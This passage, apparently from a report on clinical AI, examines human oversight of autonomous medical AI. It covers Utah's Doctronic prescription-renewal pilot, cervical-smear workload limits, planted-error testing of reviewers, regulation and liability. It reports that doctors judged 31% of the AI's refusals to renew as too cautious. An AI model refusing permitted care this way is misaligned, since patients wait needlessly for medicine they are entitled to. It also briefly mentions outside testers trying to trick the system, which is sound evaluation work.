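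Brown and colleagues (2019) compared an automated insulin system with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people over six months. Those with the automated system spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the others stayed at 59%. Insulin can kill within hours, but the sensor shows the effect of every dose, which gives the algorithm and the user a chance to correct a mistake. When a system wrongly clears an X-ray, no comparable signal reveals the error.

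### How Utah's prescription renewals work

Utah is testing AI on a much wider range of conditions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can try a product under supervision. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, to let the AI renew prescriptions. State and federal laws don't ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

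The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite its title. It allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The original list had about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded injections and controlled substances such as opioids.

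A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any recent illness, and decides whether a renewal fits the guidelines. Conflicting answers or signs of a complication also send the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

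### The rule for ending the physician checks

The agreement copies the staged release of driverless cars. In phase 1, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase 3, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

Phase 1 originally covered 250 patients in total. If nearly all of them had wanted blood-pressure tablets, the phase would have shown little about blood thinners. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must approve the move to phase 2, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, although a rarely used drug could still advance based on results for other drugs in its group.

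Even if doctors found no errors in 250 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. This is one reason phase 2 matters, but a review after the fact can only limit the harm from an error.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The AI must also hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania.

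### Results from the first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the early results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

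That makes 720 recommended renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would have held back about 65 of them, and the second doctor would have agreed on about 22 of those. Without prior review, all 65 would have gone to the pharmacy. Most may have been harmless, since the second doctor usually disagreed with the first.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, however. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and no second doctor checked the 91% of renewals that the first approved, where automation bias would be hardest to detect.

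Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% standard. But *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a human doctor might also fail the 98% test. Agreement is a weak substitute for the kind of reference standard the eye-screening trial had. A better test would follow patients with AI renewals and similar patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions, and compare their rates of bleeding, falls and hospital admissions.

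The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who had to wait needlessly. But the prescriptions checked under the old settings would be weaker evidence about the new ones, so the state would need to restart at least part of the count.

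In spring 2026, about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors and the AI disagreed, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The absence of incidents is weak evidence about how safely the AI would act alone, because a doctor had approved every prescription.

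### Objections to the Utah programme

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the programme only after it had gone live, objected most forcefully. In April it called for an immediate suspension. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

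The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. That answers the complaint about phase 1, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when the doctor's review comes after the prescription or stops for most patients. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

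A second objection is that the AI lacks relevant clinical information. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the blood test that shows failing kidneys. In Drug Topics (2026), a critic points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) fairly replies that ordinary renewals often get little attention either. Covering doctors approve them in batches, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring full records would exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share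 their records or take a free video appointment, without making either compulsory.

But the memo also acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes blood tests for patients on the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The original operating domain was evidently less safe than the state had thought, and Utah later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the headache drug butalbital. The memo also proposed questions about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal, and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

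*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises further concerns raised by Michelle Mello. She said that there was little information on how well the system worked, that no independent evaluation was planned, and that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. She also said that patients who renew without an appointment miss an opportunity for preventive care. Utah has since begun an outside evaluation and told Doctronic to remove the disclaimer, along with a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

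Some of the evidence that persuaded Utah came from a different task, diagnosing and planning treatment for patients with new complaints. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a company study of urgent-care cases in which Doctronic's AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five cases and a matching treatment plan in 99%. The study provides little evidence about whether the AI would notice that someone should stop a drug they have taken for ten years.

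Responsibility is also less clear than the state suggests. In its FAQ, the state says that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But after phase 1, the named doctor may never have seen the case. In the agreement, the state also promises not to enforce several professional-conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover claims itself.

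### Utah's programme in late 2026

Around August 2026, Doctronic was still in phase 1, so the system that many people described as autonomous still had a human in the loop. The agreement ran until October 2026. The state's FAQ, which it updated after approving newer pilots, still lists Doctronic but says that any continuation needs a new decision. It is unclear whether the state has made one.

Meanwhile the programme has grown. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care without human review, and there are about 40 more proposals, according to the state's slides. One of the three, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewing prescriptions. Its AI diagnoses mild or moderate acne from photographs and answers to set questions, then issues a first prescription for a cream or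 gel.

A doctor approves Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews the cases daily, and after that a doctor checks a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier use. A hundred patients is a very small test, but the AI can choose only from approved treatments, and a mistake in prescribing acne cream is much easier to correct than one in prescribing a blood thinner.

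### How the safeguards compare

| System | Operating domain | Fallback | Proof before review ended | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | Eye specialist | Trial against pass marks set in advance | Incident reports; patients retested yearly |
| Chest X-rays | X-rays rated normal with high confidence | Radiologist | Tests on old X-rays, then a supervised period | Maker's surveillance under European rules |
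| Skin lesions | Lesions that staff can photograph under magnification | Dermatologist | Studies, then second readings by dermatologists | Three years of further NHS evidence |
| Insulin delivery | People who wear a compatible sensor and pump | The user; a preset rate | Trials measuring glucose | Continuous readings and alarms |
| Utah renewals (planned) | Listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed | Doctronic's doctors | 250 checked prescriptions per drug group, plus state approval | Review of every renewal for 1,000 patients, then samples |

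Utah plans more human review after launch than the makers of eye-screening systems had to provide, but it asks for weaker evidence before launch. The samples reviewed later could also easily miss rare harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds after a prescription renewal will probably go to a hospital that has no reason to tell the company.

The fallback also needs enough staff, because declining a case is safe only if someone can take it before the patient runs out of tablets. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to its doctors in the early months. If the service grew to 10,000 requests a month at that rate, the doctors would have 2,800 cases a month to decide, and these would be harder than average.

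### A licence for clinical AI

In May 2026 Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in JAMA that autonomous clinical AI should need a licence. Wachter and Emanuel agreed on this three months before their public argument about doctors in the loop. Utah is considering a similar idea. One of the four long-term models in its slides resembles a physician's career. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the agency that licenses doctors would handle continuing enforcement.

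The comparison with a residency is attractive because a trainee doctor gains independence gradually, as Waymo's cars did. A licence can also carry limits, and an authority can suspend it when the holder's record gets worse. Licensing would give patients and hospitals one place to complain about a system used in thousands of clinics.

A doctor's licence is a poor model for AI in other ways. It covers nearly the whole of medicine, because examiners assume that a doctor who has passed broad tests will recognise the limits of their competence. The AI systems that act alone today are safe largely because someone else has set their limits. An update can also change every copy of a system overnight, so a licence would have to specify which updates require a new test. Utah's current agreements are easier to defend because each covers only one company, one product and a defined set of tasks.

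Radiologists objected to autonomy well before the licensing proposal. After an FDA workshop in 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the agency, asking it to wait before creating any route to approval for autonomous AI in radiology (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The societies argued that algorithms often perform poorly on new groups of patients, that scanners and imaging methods vary too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to check that an algorithm's performance would last. They wanted existing products to build a record under supervision first.

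Some of that record now exists for mammograms, notably from the Córdoba trial. The objection about differences between hospitals still matters, because software that earned its licence in one hospital may not work with another's scanners. A licensing authority could require a short supervised period at each new site, as Oxipit's approach does.

The societies were willing to accept one kind of autonomous AI immediately. It would look for signs of conditions such as emphysema or osteoporosis on scans that patients had for other reasons, and send the findings to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these signs, but the information is easy to miss in their reports. This use doesn't take reading work away from radiologists, who have a professional interest in the question, but it is also safer for patients because they still have the radiologist's report if the software misses something.

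## Workload limits, monitoring, regulation and liability

Most clinical AI still depends on a clinician's review, and the quality of that review depends partly on how many cases the clinician has to check. American law already limits that number in one job, reading cervical smears, and the limit also covers slides that a machine has read first.

### The limit on cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, collects cells from the neck of the womb on a glass slide. A laboratory worker called a cytologist searches thousands of cells for the few that might become cancer. Most slides are normal, so the work is much like checking a reliable AI.

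The limit of 100 slides a day followed a scandal, which Birdsong (2012) recounts in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on women harmed by laboratories that had missed abnormal cells. Staff in some of those laboratories were reading about 200 slides a day or more. Witnesses at congressional hearings the next year blamed overworked and unqualified staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Congress passed a law on laboratories in 1988, and the regulations that followed set the limit.

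Nobody had good data on where to set the workload limit, but Birdsong thinks one was clearly necessary. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), an FDA presentation, attributes the figure chosen to expert consensus.

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Those slides must be spread over at least eight hours, so someone who reads for four hours may examine at most 50. The total includes slides read at other laboratories, and employers must record the number of slides and hours. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor sets each person's limit based on measured accuracy and reconsiders it at least every six months.

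Other authorities chose lower numbers. New York's limit is 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for an accurate and experienced reader. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising it to 100. PathologyOutlines, an online reference work, lists daily limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends an average below 70. This range suggests that nobody knows the workload at which accuracy starts to fall.

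### Slides that a machine has read first

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects the 22 areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If the cytologist sees nothing wrong in those areas, the laboratory can report the slide as normal. Otherwise the cytologist examines the whole slide.

A slide counts as half if the cytologist looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if they then examine the whole slide. One person can therefore review up to 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The 200-slide figure came from manufacturers' trials in which cytologists read for part of a day and analysts scaled the results up to eight hours. The highest daily average, 230 slides, came from someone who read for only 4.5 hours a day.

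*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when people who check a machine's selections work faster. Three cytologists in Indiana read 9,667 smears over eight weeks, first at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a target about 15% higher. Colleagues reread every slide.

| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
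|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate, from rereading | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The increase in false negatives could be due to chance, but the drop in abnormal findings probably isn't. (The paper's figures for individual readers give 8.6% at the fastest pace instead of 8.3%, which is still a clear drop.) The slides at each pace came from different women, so a change in patients might explain part of the drop. However, the share of borderline slides that tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 48% to 59%. This suggests the hurried cytologists were reporting only the more convincing abnormalities.

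The cytologists gave a similar account in interviews, saying they had stopped looking outside the selected areas and had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Two used a timer. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

Even the fastest pace, 118 slides a day, was within the legal limit. Under the FDA's counting method, 118 slides with a fifth examined in full count as about 83, and the limit is 84 for the 6.7 hours a day that the cytologists spent reading. A similar three-person experiment with a competing machine, FocalPoint, found a larger rise in false negatives, from 1% to 6.9%. These two experiments are the most direct evidence that people check a machine's work less well as their workload grows, but they are too small to show what a safe limit would be.

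Comparisons between AI and clinicians also depend on how much time the clinicians have, so an AI that outperforms rushed clinicians might not outperform unhurried ones. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) reviewed three large trials of machine-assisted reading. It then compared machine-assisted reading with manual reading by people who read for less than six hours a day, handled no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each. Machine-assisted reading was only 81% as sensitive as manual reading under these conditions.

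The half-slide rule now applies to a newer AI system, Hologic's Genius, which shows the cytologist a gallery of suspicious cells. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a timing study of 12 cytologists. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster cytologists were about as accurate as the slower ones. But the study compared different people working at their own pace, so it doesn't show what happens when a slow reader has to speed up, as Elsheikh and colleagues' readers did. About 36% of the study's cases were abnormal, far more than a cytologist would normally see.

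No federal rule limits how many AI-drafted notes a doctor may sign in a day. A hospital could set its own limit based on hours worked, as the smear rule does. If each draft takes two minutes to check, a doctor with one free hour would get no more than 30. Longer documents would have to count for more, as a fully examined slide does. The hospital should time the checking over whole working days instead of scaling up from a short trial.

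### Planted errors as a measure of detection

To set such a limit properly, a hospital would need to know what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch, but ordinary work provides very little data on this. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 reviewed cases contain about 10 errors. A reviewer who catches six of 10 has an observed detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval).

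If the reviewer caught 60 errors out of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. At a 1% error rate, it would take 10,000 cases to produce 100 errors. Someone would also have to find the errors the reviewer missed, and a second reading is a poor way to do that. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rereading finds only about 30% of missed abnormal smears.

Planting errors solves both problems, because the tester knows where the errors are and can add as many as the test needs. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, waits for the screener to respond, and then reveals that it was a test.

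Medical tests of this kind are usually announced in advance. American cytologists and the doctors who read Pap smears must take a regular proficiency test. In the first national round, failure rates ranged from 9% to 41% depending on profession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How*. A court had earlier ordered the government to propose testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable, so HHS's *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (1995) proposed running the test at the pace of the maximum workload.

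Announced tests probably overestimate how well people do at work. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far more of the added cancers during their ordinary work than when they knew they were being studied. That research did not involve AI, and no hospital appears to have published results from routinely planting AI errors in its clinicians' work.

The difficulty of planting an AI error depends on the task. A radiology department can add an old scan with a wrong AI result to the day's list and remove the report afterwards. Visit notes are harder because the doctor would recognise an invented patient. The hospital would have to plant the error in a real patient's draft and correct it before the note took effect. If that correction failed, the patient's record would contain a false statement.

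Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding one error per 100 cases doubles a 1% error rate, and people find more of what they see more often. The measured rate would therefore be a little too high, but patients would benefit if reviewers became better at spotting the real errors. Planted errors can't measure how often reviewers override correct outputs, so the hospital would also need to include correct outputs on cases where the right answer is known.

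### Monitoring across many cases

Planted errors test the reviewer, but to find out whether the AI itself has changed, a hospital has to look at many cases together. A study of 24 American hospitals found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a pattern that a nurse responding to one alert could not have seen. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had set off many spurious ones, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The hospital also had a committee with the authority to act on such a pattern.

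Monthly totals show some failures much more clearly than others. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 mammograms a month and recommends recalling 300 women. That number would usually vary by chance between about 265 and 335. If a faulty update raised it to 400, the department would notice within the month. But if the AI began missing half of the 27 cancers it used to flag each month, recalls would fall by only about 14, which would look like ordinary variation.

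The smear rule includes a better way to find missed disease. When a woman turns out to have a severe abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any normal smears it still has from the previous five years. It must also reread at least 10% of the cases its cytologists call normal before it reports them, including some from women at higher risk. It must compare abnormal smears with later biopsies, and each reader's results with the laboratory's overall figures.

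The five-year review is efficient because it starts with the few patients known to be ill. Hospitals could review AI the same way. After each lung cancer diagnosis, for example, staff could check whether the tumour was already visible on earlier scans that the AI had rated normal. This would find some of the AI's misses without rereading thousands of healthy scans, although too late for that patient.

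### Uncertainty flags and handover rules

A system can also direct the reviewer's attention to the cases most likely to contain errors. The best evidence that this works comes from PRAIM's safety net, which led radiologists to cancers they had just missed. The evidence is weaker for the coloured lights that Qazi and colleagues tested on drafted diagnoses.

A handover rule goes further and gives the whole case to a clinician. The simplest rules use facts that the system can check, such as a blurred photograph in eye screening or a pregnancy in Utah's psychiatric pilot. Rules based on the AI's confidence can cover many more situations but, unlike the simplest rules, they fail when the AI is confidently wrong.

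Low confidence alone is not enough reason for an AI to hand a case to a clinician, because the clinician may find it just as hard. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published a method called CoDoC that accounts for this. It uses the AI's scores and clinicians' opinions on past cases with known answers to find the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI. It then hands over new cases with scores in that range.

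On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The study did not use it to treat patients. The method also requires opinions that clinicians formed without AI, and hospitals will have few recent ones once clinicians use AI for every case.

Clinicians also need time for the cases handed to them. These are harder than average, so a workload limit should give them more weight.

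### What the law requires of the supervisor

Outside cervical screening, American law on clinical AI deals mostly with the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

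In its 2022 guidance, the FDA told developers to explain the data and logic behind each recommendation. It did not exempt software for urgent decisions from the device rules, because a clinician might not have time to review the advice. A revision in January 2026 was more permissive. For example, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

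The guidance does not require hospitals to give doctors enough time for this review, or developers to show that the review catches errors. When the FDA does regulate a product, it can consider a study of clinicians and software working together, as it did with Genius. But such a study may not show how clinicians and software perform together at the end of a busy day.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator might interpret "support" to include time, but the Act does not specify a staffing level or a minimum detection rate.

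These articles do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they would apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028.

Several American states have passed laws on insurance decisions. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by saying, as Cigna did, that its system uses only simple sorting technology. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. A doctor who signed a denial after 1.2 seconds would probably break that rule, but the law sets no minimum time, and a violation would be harder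 to prove if the doctor had spent 30 seconds.

| Rule | Human role | Time or staffing | Proof that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cervical smear rule | Examine the slide, or the areas a machine selects | At most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours | Rereading of normal slides; comparison with biopsies |
| FDA decision-support exemption | Be able to review the basis for the advice | No requirement | No requirement |
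| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, override or stop the system | "Support", with no numbers | No minimum detection rate |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Decide on or review denials of care | No minimum | No requirement |

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, criticises AI laws for requiring a human to be present without making sure that the person can do the job. The smear rule shows that a law can do more, but it was easier to write because slides are easy to count and a biopsy can later show whether the reader was right.

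### Blame for accepting advice and for rejecting it

If a patient is harmed, the clinician may be sued for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat, because the clinician absorbs the legal blame for the AI's mistakes.

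Under English law, liability is likely to fall on the doctor. A patient who sues the software company has to prove that an opaque product was defective, which is difficult and expensive. The consumer protection law dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software sold without hardware. Proving that the doctor was negligent is simpler. The hospital usually pays, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. The doctor could then ask the software company to contribute, unless its contract rules that out.

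Criminal liability can also fall on the person supervising the system. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator behind the wheel with negligent homicide, while the company settled with the victim's family.

Two experiments with members of the public suggest how American juries might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice.

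Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Participants were not clearly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had made the same mistake than when the radiologist had used no AI.

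These participants read short descriptions online and did not hear evidence or discuss the case with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. But a radiologist who expected juries to react this way would have a strong reason to follow up everything the AI flagged. That would reduce one kind of false override, the dismissal of a correct warning, but it would lead to more unnecessary tests and would not help detect diseases that the AI fails to flag.

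### Proposals to share liability

The legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham propose that clinicians and software companies pay into a joint insurance scheme that compensates patients harmed by AI. Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the AI predict the results of each treatment option, rather than recommend one such as insulin. The doctor and patient would use those predictions to decide. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision they had actually made. This approach suits choices that depend on a patient's goals better than tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan.

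The EU's new directive on defective products covers software, and EU countries have to apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a case is so technically complex that a patient would struggle to prove that the product caused the harm, a court can presume that it did, and the company then has to show otherwise.

Htin would give hospitals and developers separate duties. A hospital would be negligent if it relied on human review without designing the work around what people can do, or without training staff to handle the AI's failures. If AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard. Both would have to monitor the AI and report serious failures. One weakness is that a developer could follow a standard on paper and still sell software whose errors clinicians rarely catch.

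Htin bases these duties on a formula that American courts sometimes use to decide negligence. Skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a careful check of an AI draft costs $4 of a doctor's time, and one draft in 10,000 contains an error that would cause $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10 per draft. If doctors catch 60% of such errors, each check prevents $6 of harm, so a hospital that skips it is negligent. If overworked doctors catch only 30%, each check prevents $3 of harm and isn't worth its cost. The hospital would then have to look for a better precaution, such as giving each doctor fewer drafts. A court could not tell which case applied unless someone had measured the detection rate.
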